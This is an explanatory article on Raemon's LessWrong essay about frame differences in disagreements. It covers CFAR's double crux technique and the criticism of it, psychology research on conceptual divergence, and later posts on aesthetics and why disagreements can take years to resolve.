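# Noticing Frame Differences: Raemon on disagreements that facts do not settle

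## The post and the technique it builds on

*Noticing Frame Differences* is an essay that Raemon published on 30 September 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum devoted to careful reasoning and the future of artificial intelligence. It is about long arguments that stay unresolved even though the people involved are trying in good faith to understand each other. Raemon suggests that the trouble "could be due to people operating in entirely different frames", and not only to disagreement about facts, which is the usual explanation. A frame is a way of seeing, thinking or communicating that a person brings to a conversation, often without noticing it. For example, someone who complains about a belittling boss may want sympathy. A friend who responds with a theory of the boss's behaviour has then misread the conversation, even if the theory is correct.

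Raemon makes a modest claim, mainly that people who miss a frame difference may waste a lot of time. Raemon doesn't estimate how many stubborn disagreements come from frames, and ends the post by admitting to often being unsure what to do after noticing a frame difference.

Raemon (Raymond Arnold) is a moderator and a member of the team that runs LessWrong, and has been an organiser in its community since 2011. The essay is the fourth of seven posts in a sequence about a technique called double crux, and is hard to understand without knowing that technique.

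### How double crux works

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, devised double crux as an alternative to debate. According to Sarah Constantin's *Gleanings from Double Crux on "The Craft is Not The Community"* (2017), even a respectful debate is a contest between opinions, whereas two people doing a double crux work together to find the exact point on which they differ. They can still debate afterwards, without talking past each other.

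*Crux*, by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm, calls a belief C a crux for another belief B if changing my mind about C would also change my mind a lot about B. Its cruxes for "it's raining" include that I am outdoors with water falling on my head and that I am not dreaming. Sabien's *Double Crux*, the handbook version of the technique, has a more practical example, in which I favour school dress codes because I think they reduce distraction and soften the differences between rich and poor pupils. If someone showed me that they do neither, I might well drop my support or discover that I had some other reason all along.

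A double crux is a crux that two people share from opposite sides. They disagree about a statement A. They also disagree about a statement B, and either of them might change position on A after changing position on B. Sabien sets out the search for such a statement in five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence counts, as when one person thinks something 60% likely and the other 90%.
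2. Operationalize it, which means defining the terms and picking a specific test case. "Should you be more outgoing?" becomes "Should you have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday morning?"
3. Seek double cruxes. Each person can list cruxes alone and then compare lists, or the two can work aloud, giving reasons for their claims and naming what would make them give those claims up.
4. Resonate. Both people spend time imagining themselves on each side of the proposed crux, put the resolution as an if-then statement, and check whether they feel any unspoken hesitation about it.
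5. Repeat. The first candidate often turns out to rest on something else, and the pair go round again.

The pair can succeed without settling the original question. In Sabien's school example, they have succeeded once both agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying, and should not otherwise. They may still disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, but they have replaced a dispute about policy with a question that somebody could study.

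In an ordinary argument, people have good reason to hide their cruxes. A debater who wants to win may include the true crux among eleven supporting points so that the opponent wastes effort on the other ten. Double crux requires people to give up that protection, so it needs some trust. It also takes time, and Sabien advises against it when the issue is unimportant or relations are strained. The handbook's theoretical support is Aumann's agreement theorem, a result in probability theory that says perfectly rational reasoners should come to agree under idealized conditions. Sabien calls the step from that theorem to everyday disputes tentative and notes that nobody has formally studied the method.

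### Do beliefs have cruxes?

The main objection came from Gregory Lewis, who had worked in public health and who argued on LessWrong in October 2017 that considered beliefs seldom rest on one crux. Lewis thought that on most hard questions, a careful person's confidence comes from many considerations of middling weight. For example, Lewis doubts that God exists and thinks the existence of evil is a good argument for that doubt, but would expect to remain fairly sceptical for other reasons if somebody refuted the argument. A believer who came to accept the argument might likewise have other reasons to go on believing. If single cruxes are rare, cruxes shared by two opponents must be even rarer.

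A crux can also matter more to one person than to the other. Lewis had a bet with Carl Shulman about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, was doing good research. Losing would have changed Lewis's mind substantially, but Shulman might have kept his favourable opinion after losing, because it could rest on other evidence.

Lewis later added an argument from probability. Take the strict sense of the word, in which anyone who gives up C must give up B. Then B is never true where C is false, so B cannot be more probable than C:

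P(B) ≤ P(C)

Someone might be 90% sure that raising taxes is bad, name "it would cause a recession" as the crux, and be only 60% sure of the recession. These numbers are inconsistent, because if the tax rise is bad only if it causes a recession, it can't be more than 60% likely to be bad. Lewis expected people to break the rule often, and offered to bet at five to one that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the method would break it. Lewis thought such people had found what English already calls strong considerations.

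Bensinger and colleagues define a crux more loosely, requiring only that losing it would change one's mind "a lot". This avoids the strict rule, but the tax example still doesn't meet the definition. Someone who is 90% sure that the tax rise is bad but only 60% sure of a recession must think the rise at least 75% likely to be bad even without a recession. Ruling out a recession would therefore lower their confidence by at most 15 percentage points, which is not a large change of mind.

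People connected with CFAR replied at length, and their replies differed. Duncan Sabien said that CFAR had taught the technique to several hundred people over about two years, and that they had found double cruxes far more often than one would guess. Sabien's explanation was that most people, most of the time, do not weigh evidence in the way Lewis described, but switch views quite suddenly and collect reasons afterwards. A belief with twenty reasons listed beneath it may therefore depend on only one of them. Sabien conceded that readers who already take care over their beliefs would probably get less out of the method.

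A colleague named Dan said that a typical belief has many cruxes, any one of which could overturn it, and gave figures from CFAR workshops. There, 124 people had paired off, looked for something to disagree about and tried the technique for about twenty minutes with staff on hand. Of these, 49% reported finding a double crux. They rated the value of their conversation at 8.08 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.56 among those who answered no or partly no. The difference is small, given that finding a double crux was the goal of the exercise. The figures are also weak evidence about disputes that have lasted for years, because participants reported their own results at the end of a class, on topics they had chosen a few minutes before trying the technique.

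Sabien also described an informal comparison at one workshop. Half the group learned double crux in the usual way, while Sabien talked the other half through how truth-seeking conversations go wrong. The double crux half did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve real disagreements. But Sabien pointed out that only that half had learned to turn a dispute into concrete observations or predictions. The advantage may have come entirely from this second step of the method, not from the cruxes. Lewis gave all this evidence little weight because the people vouching for double crux had either invented it or paid to learn it.

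Eli Tyre, who was then doing most of CFAR's work on the technique, agreed with much of the criticism. Tyre had seen double crux resolve disagreements completely, but mostly between CFAR staff, and thought that a single crux on one side was often useful enough. But Tyre disagreed that having many reasons for a belief means it has no crux. A person can have many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, from textbooks to school experiments, and all of them become irrelevant if the person is on the moon. Tyre suggested that in many stubborn disputes, the two sides similarly differ over which evidence matters because each takes a different background for granted, and that background is hard to notice. This answers Lewis on the narrow point, since a belief with many supports can still have a crux beneath them, though such a crux is much harder to find.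 Tyre's suggestion also comes close to what Raemon would write about two years later.

### The gap that the frames post fills

Raemon had already discussed the problem in *Musings on Double Crux (and "Productive Disagreement")*, a 2017 post that asked why the technique had failed to spread beyond CFAR's immediate circle. Raemon attributed this partly to the many skills it requires, from noticing one's own defensiveness to letting the other person change position without losing face. Another reason was that people sometimes disagree about which frame to use for judging what is true. They then end up discussing basic questions about knowledge, which often takes more time and effort than the matter is worth. Raemon thought that the long dispute between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky over AI might be a case of this, and that dispute later became one of the motives for the frames post.

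A reader of *Musings on Double Crux* described the same shift to a deeper disagreement. The reader had twice tried to settle a practical question by double crux, and both conversations ended up on how to add together the welfare of different people. Both participants were utilitarians, but they still could not make the method work. Another commenter objected that reaching a philosophical difference is a success, since the pair now know what divides them and can stop arguing about things that would change nobody's mind. Both commenters can be right, because finding the root of a disagreement is useful but does not give two people a way to go on from there.

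The 2019 sequence, *Keep your beliefs cruxy and your frames explicit*, starts with how long the technique can take. Some disagreements take hours to resolve and others take years, but people can practise the underlying skill at any time by noticing what would change their own minds. In the opening post, *What product are you building?*, Raemon distinguishes conversations in which people are just spending time together from those in which they are making something that somebody will use. The "product" can be a website, a surprise party, a new set of norms among friends or a shared intuition about a philosophical puzzle. People get confused when they are building different products.

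The second post, "Doublecrux is for Building Products", appeared on 17 July 2019 and argues for the claim in its title, which Raemon had made briefly in a comment while the sequence was unfinished. Two people who build something together and keep repeating their reasons to each other will waste time, and may end up with a confused compromise that serves neither plan. If they are only arguing for fun, they can carry on. Raemon had in mind the LessWrong team, which had persistent disputes about the design of the site and about whether to scrap its underlying software framework. This view of when double crux is worth the effort also matters for interpreting the workshop figures, because a pair who pick a topic for practice have little at stake in the answer.

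In the third post, "Keep Your Beliefs Cruxy", Raemon argues that people should work out the cruxes of their important beliefs before a heated disagreement begins. When Raemon made this case in the same comment thread, another user called the task computationally intractable, because a new fact about the code, the staff or world politics could overturn any belief about a software schedule. Raemon replied that nobody needs to map everything. It would be enough to spend an extra half hour during a difficult conversation working out the most important cruxes and remembering the result.

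All of this advice assumes that the two people want the same thing from the conversation. Sabien reasons that if two moral, intelligent people still disagree, they must hold different underlying beliefs, which the five steps are meant to find. The steps work on statements that both people can put into words and regard as relevant. *Noticing Frame Differences* begins with Alice and Bob, who meet this condition. Each has an explicit model of how something works, with parts that the other's model lacks (LessWrong users call such parts "gears"). They may use one word for two different things or reason at different levels of detail, and each may come away thinking the other slightly mad. Raemon still writes that "Alice and Bob have it easy", because both are trying to exchange causal models.

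Other people want to share feelings or to negotiate, and have no model to offer for comparison. People can also be mismatched over double crux itself. One person may present a case and wait for a rebuttal while the other looks for reasons to change their own mind, and finding a shared crux about the topic won't help either of them see what has gone wrong. Lewis objected that beliefs seldom have the structure the technique looks for, but Raemon's point would hold even if every belief had a good crux. The three later posts continue the discussion, including differences of aesthetics and how long a disagreement can reasonably take to resolve.

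The essay drew more attention than much of the sequence, with 212 points from readers' votes and 39 comments. The posts on building products and on picture frames got about 35 points each. LessWrong users were still linking to the essay in January 2026. They also discussed it in the site's 2019 Review, in which users nominated and voted on posts from that year, with results in February 2021. One reader wrote there that in several debates over the previous year, a respected person had seemed to be talking nonsense, and that they now suspected a different frame instead. Another valued being able to notice such differences and said they thought "quite differently about disagreements" since reading the post. A third nominated it mainly for its diagrams, which they remembered better than the details of the argument. None of these readers described a disagreement that the idea had helped to end.

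## How to notice a frame difference and check that it is one

In *Noticing Frame Differences*, Raemon explains frames through pairs of invented characters. Alice and Bob are in a gears-oriented frame. They compare their causal models and, if all goes well, both leave with a single model that combines the two.

Clark and Dwight are talking about how they feel, perhaps to sort out their relationship or to help Clark understand a recent frustration. People who like explicit models often accept such talk because feelings carry information. Raemon agrees, but says this isn't why many people talk about their feelings. They find emotions interesting in themselves and think you understand them through experience, not by building a model. Someone who treats Clark's mood as useful data may still miss what Clark wants.

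Erica is Frank's boss, and they are discussing whether to cancel Frank's project. Frank argues that the project makes money and that cancelling it would alienate the team. Erica answers that other projects make more and that the team's feelings don't matter to the company. But Frank is due for a promotion that would put him on a more equal footing with Erica, and most of what is at stake for them is money and status. If Alice and Clark overheard them, Alice might notice basic mistakes about the project's value, and Clark might notice that Erica is ignoring the team's morale. Both would be right, but neither would have understood that Erica and Frank are using these arguments to negotiate. Erica and Frank may both know this, or they may sincerely believe everything they are saying, in which case asking them what the conversation is about won't help.

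George and Hannah are negotiating too, but they want a trade that benefits them both, and if they can't find one, they leave each other alone. Erica and Frank may instead assume that one person's gain is the other's loss, and that they mainly need to establish who would win a fight. If George tried to trade with Frank, George might get hurt, or Frank might destroy something they could have shared.

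### Mismatches within a frame

Mismatches between these broad frames are fairly easy to notice. Mismatches within a shared broad frame are harder to notice, because the two people expect to understand each other. For example, Alice may need a particular car engine repaired, while Bob is enjoying a chat about engines and would happily change the subject. Or Alice may be debating while Bob is doing a double crux. If Bob then switches to a position neither of them had considered, he will think the conversation is working, and Alice may think she has won.

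People who disagree may also have different ontologies, meaning the things and categories they use to describe a subject. An economist may describe everything as transactions, and a programmer may describe the same things as functions that call one another. Each has trouble following what the other says, even when it is true. In a joke by David Chapman, who writes about the limits of formal rationality, someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is. When they can't find it, they learn that it is in the cells of the eggplant.

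Frames can also differ in conversations about feelings. Clark may want a quick exchange that builds a connection, while Dwight thinks each of them should speak at length as the other listens. Clark may also identify strongly with his feelings, while Dwight sees feelings as temporary experiences. People can also mix frames, as when an artist won't consider a programming career because of an old conflict with a parent.

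### Purpose, attention and evidence

Some readers of the essay could not tell what Raemon meant by "frame". Raemon explained in a follow-up post that the word combined three metaphors, and illustrated them with a new couple, also called Alice and Bob, who argue about the minimum wage.

The first metaphor is a picture frame, from which a viewer can tell whether a photograph is a casual snapshot or a formal portrait. The frame stands for the purpose of a conversation. Alice may think she and Bob are working out the best policy, while Bob mainly wants to avoid a fight. Even if they agree that the conversation is really about their relationship, they can still misread each other. Alice may see mocking Bob's position as playful and a sign that they are comfortable together, while Bob may find the jokes disrespectful and take political disagreement as evidence that they are incompatible in the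 long run.

The second is a window, representing what a person looks at. Alice has read economics blogs and first asks whether an employer would still find it profitable to hire one more worker. Bob has read socialist blogs and asks what is fair and who has power. Alice's friends run small businesses and struggle with regulations, while Bob's friends earn the minimum wage and can't pay their bills. Each may accept that the other's points are true and relevant, but still become suspicious because their own points don't seem to matter enough to the other.

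The third is a framework, meaning how ideas fit together and what counts as evidence. Like the chassis of a car, it only accepts certain parts. Alice relies on the basic economic principle that people buy less of something when its price goes up. Bob has read studies which found that raising the minimum wage did not increase unemployment, and he thinks data should overrule theory. Alice trusts the theory enough to suspect that Bob's studies are cherry-picked or too small to detect the effect.

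The three tend to occur together. Alice and Bob may discover that they wanted different things from the conversation and agree to attend to Bob's feelings as well as the policy question, but Alice may still do it badly because she has practised following arguments and not reading facial expressions. People can also be wrong about frames, including their own. Alice may sincerely believe she cares only about good policy while arguing in a way that makes her feel clever, and Bob may be so alert to slights that he imagines some.

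The framework metaphor is the closest of the three to ordinary factual disagreement. Whether Bob's studies were large enough to detect job losses is a factual question that a statistician could help answer. How far a well-established theory should outweigh conflicting results is much harder to settle that way. Many real disputes involve both kinds of question, so it helps to ask how much two people would still disagree if they agreed on the facts.

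### A check with numbers

Raemon suggests suspecting a frame difference when a conversation keeps going nowhere for months or even years. But a factual dispute can last just as long if nobody has found the fact it depends on. The check below illustrates how to tell the two apart. It isn't part of Raemon's post or CFAR's teaching, and no study has tested it.

Suppose the claim is that a planned rise in the minimum wage would destroy many jobs in a city. Alice thinks this 40% likely and Bob 2%, a gap of 38 percentage points. They choose another statement, B, and each of them answers three questions: how likely B is, how likely the claim would be if B proved true, and how likely it would be if B proved false. Each person's answers should fit the rule

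P(claim) = P(B) × P(claim if B is true) + P(not B) × P(claim if B is false)

The first B is "most local employers cannot raise their prices to cover the higher wages". Alice is 90% sure of B, and would put the claim at 43% if B were true and 13% if B were false. Her numbers fit the rule, because 0.9 × 43% + 0.1 × 13% = 40%. Bob gives B only 5%, and would put the claim at 30% if B were true and 0.5% if B were false, which gives about 2%. The second B is "the neighbouring city lost jobs after a similar rise". Both think it 50% likely, and neither would change their estimate of the claim much on learning whether it was true.

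| | Alice on the claim | Bob on the claim | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 40% | 2% | 38 |
| Employers cannot raise prices | 43% | 30% | 13 |
| Employers can raise prices | 13% | 0.5% | 12.5 |
| Neighbouring city lost jobs | 45% | 3% | 42 |
| Neighbouring city did not lose jobs | 35% | 1% | 34 |

The statement about prices is a good double crux. Alice and Bob disagree strongly about it, and settling it would remove about two thirds of the gap whichever of them was right, so a survey of employers would be worth their time. The statement about the neighbouring city is a poor double crux because the gap would stay near 38 points whatever they found out.

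A gap can also be measured as a ratio. At the start, Alice's probability is 20 times Bob's. If it turns out that employers can raise their prices, her 13% is 26 times his 0.5%, so the gap has grown by this measure. Ratios are a better guide than percentage points when the claim is about a rare disaster and both people have to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

If Alice and Bob try ten statements and none closes the gap, they may have a frame difference, but they haven't proved it. As Lewis argued, their beliefs may rest on many small considerations, each of which closes little of the gap, though all of them together would close it. They may have missed the right statement, or they may know of a good one that nobody can settle for twenty years, such as how the rise would affect the careers of people who are now at school. Or one of them may be giving false numbers in order to win.

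A frame difference is more likely if the statements keep failing for the same reason, for example because Alice would dismiss any local study and Bob would dismiss any argument from theory. It is also more likely if a third person asks them separately what the conversation is for and they give different answers. The check can also miss a frame difference, because Alice and Bob could find an excellent double crux about wages while Bob still feels that Alice doesn't respect him.

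### Divergence and misalignment

The psychology paper *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) draws a related but more exactly defined distinction between divergence, a difference in judgment, and misalignment, a difference in how two people represent the thing they are judging. If Galileo gives the statement "the sun is the centre of the universe" a probability P_G and Pope Urban VIII gives it P_U, their divergence is |P_G − P_U|. The gap in the wage example is a divergence.

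Psychologists usually measure misalignment by asking two people to rate how similar pairs of items are and then correlating their ratings. The invented ratings below run from 0 (nothing in common) to 10 (almost the same).

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage and a tax on sugar | 8 | 1 |
| Minimum wage and the right to strike | 2 | 9 |
| A tax on sugar and the right to strike | 1 | 1 |
| "A very small rise would do little harm" | 80% | 80% |

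Alice and Bob give the same answer to the question in the last row, so their divergence on it is zero. But Alice thinks of the minimum wage as raising a price, like a sugar tax, while Bob thinks of it as giving workers power, like a strike. Their similarity ratings correlate at about −0.4, where 1 would mean the same pattern. They might well disagree about a very large rise in the minimum wage.

In astronomy, too, early sun-centred models and earth-centred models gave very similar predictions of where the planets would appear. Anyone who compared only the predictions would have concluded that Galileo and the Pope agreed. Conversely, Oktar and colleagues show that two people may both believe that scientific research produced a vaccine and still disagree about making it compulsory, because one of them distrusts academic research. That difference can go unnoticed if nobody asks about trust.

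Misalignment also helps explain why sharing evidence sometimes fails. Suppose one person expects a source to be right more often than wrong, and another expects the reverse. When the source argues that humans are changing the climate, the first person becomes more confident that they are and the second less confident, and further statements drive them further apart. Evidence can also fit both views equally well. The stars look the same size all year, which astronomers could explain either by a stationary earth or by stars that are extremely far away. The cycles of Venus were more useful because the two theories led to different predictions about them. A good double crux must also be something about which the two views lead to different predictions.

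*Dimensions of Disagreement* is a theoretical paper. *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs* (Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo, *Cognition*, 2026) reports a later experiment on whether people's sense of disagreement simply tracks divergence. In it, 238 American adults rated how true three statements about science, religion, politics or morality were. Each participant then saw the supposed beliefs of twelve other people and rated how much they disagreed with each person. The researchers compared statistical models by how well each predicted ratings that were not used to fit it.

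The size of the gap mattered, but a model that used only the gap and whether the two beliefs fell on opposite sides of the midpoint did clearly worse than one that added two factors: how extreme the participant's own view was, and whether the other person was at least as extreme on the same side. Extremity accounted for most of the improvement. The experiment did not measure representations, so it isn't direct evidence of misalignment, but it does suggest that asking for numbers is much better than relying on a feeling of being far apart. Bob, at 2%, might feel the disagreement about wages more strongly than Alice does at 40%, although the gap is the same for both.

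The evidence that people represent ordinary things differently comes from a separate study, *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked half of their 1,799 participants about animals and half about American politicians. A typical question was whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Participants each answered 36 such questions about one animal or politician, then answered them again, and gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases. Two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. The researchers used a statistical method that groups similar patterns of answers and allows for inconsistent ones. They estimated that even common concepts have at least ten to thirty versions across people.

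Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer. Their guesses stayed at about two thirds for most of the range of true figures, and most people thought they were in the majority even when almost nobody shared their answer. This supports Raemon's claim that frame differences are easy to miss, at least where they involve the meanings of words.

Such differences can affect communication, though the evidence is thin. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, found that some people consistently judge similarity by category, so that a train is like a motorcycle, while others give more weight to things that occur together, such as a train and a platform. In a guessing game, 48 people each wrote three one-word clues for each of twenty words, and 154 others tried to guess the words. Guesses were more accurate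 when the clue writer and the guesser had similar habits of judgment. The effect was small, with a confidence interval that reached zero, and it appeared only when the researchers measured those habits with manufactured objects, not animals. The players also couldn't ask each other what they meant, as people can in a real conversation.

People may also disagree about a label because the case is borderline. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, in *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025), had 253 people adjust cartoon faces to look happy, sad or ambiguous, and asked 684 others to rate the emotions in them. Raters disagreed more about whether the ambiguous faces were positive or negative overall. But when they rated how happy a face was, their ratings varied more for the clearly happy faces than for the ambiguous ones. So a borderline case and a difference in concepts can each produce disagreement.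 Someone facing a borderline case should be unsure and may answer differently the next time, whereas someone with a different concept can be confident and consistent.

None of these experiments followed a dispute that had lasted for months, and they cover only part of what Raemon means by a frame. Similarity ratings can show that Alice and Bob picture the minimum wage differently, but not that one of them wants to settle a policy question and the other wants reassurance. Alice and Bob also have good reason to test more than one statement, because a single answer is enough to reveal a divergence, but detecting misalignment takes answers to many related questions.

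### Is the idea too vague to test?

One commenter asked Raemon to define "frame" more rigorously, so that people could make specific predictions from the idea and see where it failed. Raemon replied that the idea wasn't yet an attempt at science. It rested on about ten cases, each with many variables, and Raemon didn't know which variables mattered. Raemon argued that an early zoologist with no definition of "animal" would do better to point at a few animals than to invent a definition that was almost certainly wrong. The commenter also suggested studying one kind of frame clash properly before moving on to others. Raemon answered that each deep disagreement had been different, and estimated having partly resolved about five and made no obvious progress on another five.

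This reply is candid, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. If any conversation that goes badly can count as a frame difference, calling it one explains very little. Parts of the idea could still be tested. If mismatched purposes keep disputes going, pairs who agree beforehand on what their conversation is for should settle more disputes than pairs who don't. Duan and Lupyan's guessing game is a small test of this kind for word meanings, and researchers could design similar tests for purposes and standards of evidence.

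The AI researcher Richard Ngo later tried to build a theory of knowledge around the term. In *Meta-rationality and frames* (2023), Ngo defines a frame as a cluster of mental entities and processes that tend to be active together, including beliefs, habits, skills and values. The examples include environmentalism, Darwinism, Stoicism and ambition, so the concept is broader than Raemon's. Ngo rejects "worldview" as too large in scale and "lens" because it suggests only interpretation, but admits that the definition of "frame" is very vague.

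In a second post, *Frames in context*, Ngo argues that we can't judge frames simply as true or false. For example, an economist might accurately predict the effects of many climate policies, while an environmentalist makes a few large predictions, such as that those policies won't keep carbon dioxide below a certain level. The environmentalist may consider most of the economist's predictions irrelevant, so counting correct predictions won't settle who understands the subject better. This is also a problem for the check with numbers, because a statement can only help resolve the disagreement if both people think it matters.

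A reader asked how a frame differs from a model or a hypothesis. Ngo replied that competing hypotheses exclude one another while frames can overlap, and that models usually just describe the world while many frames also contain values. For example, people who stop believing in a god usually also drop the moral rules specific to that religion. But Ngo conceded that the broader the concept is, the harder it is to work out what to expect or do based on it. Ngo wrote a later post in the series in 2023 and published it afterwards with a note, which still broadly endorsed the ideas but said that Ngo now tried to be much more precise and no longer used the word "frame" very much.

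## What to do once a frame difference is found

*Noticing Frame Differences* has no general method for handling a frame difference. Raemon writes that the right response depends a lot on context, and promises later posts on "what has sometimes worked for me" and on what hasn't. The suggestions below come from those posts, the comment threads around them and one example in the essay itself. They are based on Raemon's own experience, not on experiments.

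### Naming the frame, changing it or dropping the subject

The quickest thing to try is for each person to say what they think the conversation is for. This takes a minute or two, and skipping it can waste far more time. Raemon and another LessWrong user once argued for an hour about norms for short posts on the site, and went through the same reasons three times.

Two commenters disliked Raemon's advice to make frames explicit. One said that most of the reasons for a belief are unconscious, and that putting a thought into words too early can make it harder to think clearly. The other had seen people use demands for explicitness to win arguments. At a conference, this commenter had said that pulling people away from their communities harms those communities. The reply was that the benefits were concrete, so the commenter would have to prove the harm step by step or see it ignored. But someone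 else in the thread pointed out that asking for explicit reasons can also protect people from having their minds changed in ways they wouldn't endorse.

Raemon answered that an explicit frame is different from an explicit claim. People often don't notice that they are allowing only provable claims, and naming the frame lets them discuss whether they should. Raemon also thought people should know their own frames but need not always reveal them. Revealing a frame makes sense with someone trusted, over something important, and much less sense with someone who is really negotiating or making threats. If an assumption is hard to describe, the two people can give it a placeholder name and return to it later.

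Naming the frame won't help much if one person can't yet bear to discuss the subject. In the essay, Dwight is an artist who earns little and wants a new career. Alice suggests programming, which pays well and he could start after a three-month course. Dwight tells her not to talk to him about it, because his father always pushed him towards programming in an authoritarian way. Alice is weighing pros and cons, and giving him more facts about salaries won't help.

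She could accept that programming isn't for Dwight. But it might suit him, and it may be most useful to give him room to sort out his feelings about his father on his own. If he trusts her, she can shift the conversation to feelings and ask questions that help him say what seems so bad about programming. If he doesn't trust her or doesn't want to talk about it, Raemon thinks it is probably best to change the subject. Raemon has also advised people who switch frames to do so deliberately, say that they are doing it, and make sure the other person understands the new frame. Otherwise the switch can look like a tactic.

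### Three days on who should clean up

*Propagating Facts into Aesthetics*, a later post in Raemon's sequence, gives the fullest example of a frame disagreement that made progress. Raemon and Oliver Habryka, both on the LessWrong team, argued for three days about whether people in a community should help each other with small things.

Raemon valued a community in which everyone notices when someone is hurting or a room is messy, and does something about it. The rationalist community in Berkeley, California, seemed to lack this. People felt alienated and distrustful, and either shared spaces stayed dirty or one person cleaned up after everybody. Raemon thought this was harmful and also found it ugly.

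Habryka favoured systems and specialization. If people can hold about seven things in mind at once, using one of those slots to monitor their surroundings is a large loss, especially in a community whose main work is thinking. They would do better to automate what they can, hire cleaners and pay somebody properly for whatever is left.

Several of Raemon's beliefs changed:

- Raemon came to agree that a long-term organisation with serious funding should usually hire a cleaning service.
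- Raemon had believed that small favours build the trust that people need for larger projects. Another acquaintance, Satvik, asked whether startup founders really team up because they have helped each other take out the trash, or because they share a vision and principles. Raemon thought back over some experiences and found the second explanation more accurate.
- Raemon also got a clearer idea of where shared chores do make sense. A household or a new organisation can't afford a cleaner more than about once a week, and people make messes much more often than that. Shared chores can also give members of a community a sense that the space is theirs, which may matter less in a company.

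Raemon still thought Habryka was missing some things, and still felt that something beautiful was being lost, like the small-town life in a Miyazaki film.

During the argument, Raemon explored Habryka's outlook, first by understanding what it was like to be Habryka, who found specialization obviously right, and how this view fit with his other beliefs. Raemon then imagined being a Raemon who felt the same way, without adopting the view, and compared this to trying on a new outfit in front of a mirror. Afterwards, Raemon could see some beauty in well-designed systems and still held the ideal of mutual help, but with more qualifications.

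This is one person's account of a successful conversation, and it doesn't record whether Habryka changed his mind about anything. Most of what changed was also fairly factual, such as what cleaners cost and why founders trust each other. Ordinary double crux might have reached those points, but it would probably have missed why they mattered so much to Raemon. He would have had little cause to look into that in a discussion only about cleaning costs.

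### Tracing a taste back to facts

According to Raemon, people's sense of what is beautiful or ugly, which the post calls an aesthetic, combines values, strategies and an ontology, meaning the categories in which they see the world. People choose strategies that serve their values. Using those strategies affects their ontology, which makes the original values seem more important. For example, someone who values mutual help habitually notices who needs a hand, then starts to see a community as a network of small favours and a hired cleaner as a sign that a favour is missing. Raemon thinks it is important to ask whether something is beautiful or ugly, as well as whether it is good or bad, because people often seem to think in those terms. Raemon calls this a fairly strong claim, weakly held.

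If part of an aesthetic rests on factual beliefs, learning new facts can change it. Raemon found swamps ugly and forests beautiful, and asked where those feelings came from. The dislike came partly from fantasy games, in which swamps are places of disease and corrupt magic, and partly from real mosquitoes and ground that turned out to be algae. Raemon's sister, who evaluates land for construction, said that swamps filter water and that draining them carelessly makes the local water worse. Raemon also remembered that the last visit to a truly wild forest had involved plenty of mosquitoes, and brambles that drew blood. After this, Raemon still found swamps ugly, but less so.

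The method has limits, some of which Raemon admits. Deserts have few resources, yet Raemon finds them beautiful and doesn't know why. Revising a taste this way also assumes that a person wants to be consistent and to believe true things, which is itself a preference. The result also depends on which facts someone happens to collect, so a person who looked up the history of malaria might like swamps even less.

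Raemon warns against rushing or forcing the process, because a sense of beauty often carries information. Experienced programmers learn to dislike tangled code before they can say what is wrong with it, and they are often right that it contains bugs. But taste can also influence belief. Raemon quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who describes how a true belief can come to seem embarrassing. He first avoids stating it, then looks down on people who do, and finally has trouble remembering that it is true. Raemon still recommends taking arguments at face value first and turning to aesthetics only if that fails.

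### Why it may take years

In *Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution* (4 December 2019), Raemon thinks "years" is a fairly common timeframe for resolving deep frame disagreements. Even after 20 hours of serious effort, Raemon says, two people can each still feel that the other is missing the point. After about a year of occasional discussion, the LessWrong team still hadn't resolved many disagreements about the site's design, though its members understood each other's reasons better and had sometimes found a third solution.

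The post gives five reasons for the delay:

1. Explaining a complicated view may take 30 hours, while people rarely set aside more than four at a time and often don't finish.
2. An idea can take an hour to explain and a year to absorb. Someone may accept that a social pattern exists but only really believe in it after seeing it a few times.
3. The first people to explain an idea may do it so badly that the listener dismisses everyone who later says something similar.
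4. The right explanation has to come at the right moment, and that can take many attempts.
5. People may not feel free to change their minds until enough of those around them have done so.

Only the first two mention frame differences. The other three could delay agreement on a plain matter of fact, so a dispute that has lasted for years isn't strong evidence of a frame difference. Raemon has also seen major disagreements end within hours, or even five minutes. He suggests that a disagreement likely to take years may not be worth pursuing unless the two people are building something together.

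Two commenters, Bendini and Romeo, thought this made slow progress sound too natural. Bendini argued that if people debate something for a month and get nowhere, either their process is broken or somebody isn't really trying. Bendini had spoken to everyone on the LessWrong team and considered them conflict-avoidant and unused to tying their beliefs to testable predictions. Romeo argued that incentives were to blame, because people often gain by pretending to want the same thing. They therefore disguise a conflict over aims as one over methods, and nobody has much reason to uncover it.

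Raemon accepted much of this, agreeing that most people don't practise disagreeing well and explaining that "years" was meant as the default for people who aren't really trying. But Raemon thought that one person making an honest effort could get only halfway or less. If I look openly at the evidence while you just push your agenda, I may lose ground in a political fight without either of us getting closer to the truth. Raemon wanted a procedure that would let both sides disarm together. One commenter suggested that they start by listing their claims in order of importance and sorting the evidence into what outsiders can verify, circumstantial evidence, personal experience and intuition. That seems practical, and it would quickly show whether two people were relying on different kinds of evidence, but it wouldn't tell them which kind should count for more.

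### Can argument settle a clash of frames?

Another reader of the *Karate Kid* post doubted that skill would be enough. People who differ about what counts as evidence can't agree on a standard first, because they would need a standard to choose one. Fogelin had made a related argument in philosophy in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985).

Fogelin begins with a couple planning a shopping route. One wants to pick up the fish last, and the other wants to go to the supermarket last so that the ice cream won't melt. They can argue about this because they share many unstated beliefs, including ones about the local geography and the merits of fresh fish. Normal arguments also need a shared way of settling disputes, as when baseball fans check the record book. Fogelin argues that without this shared background, people can still use the language of argument, but it no longer has a point.

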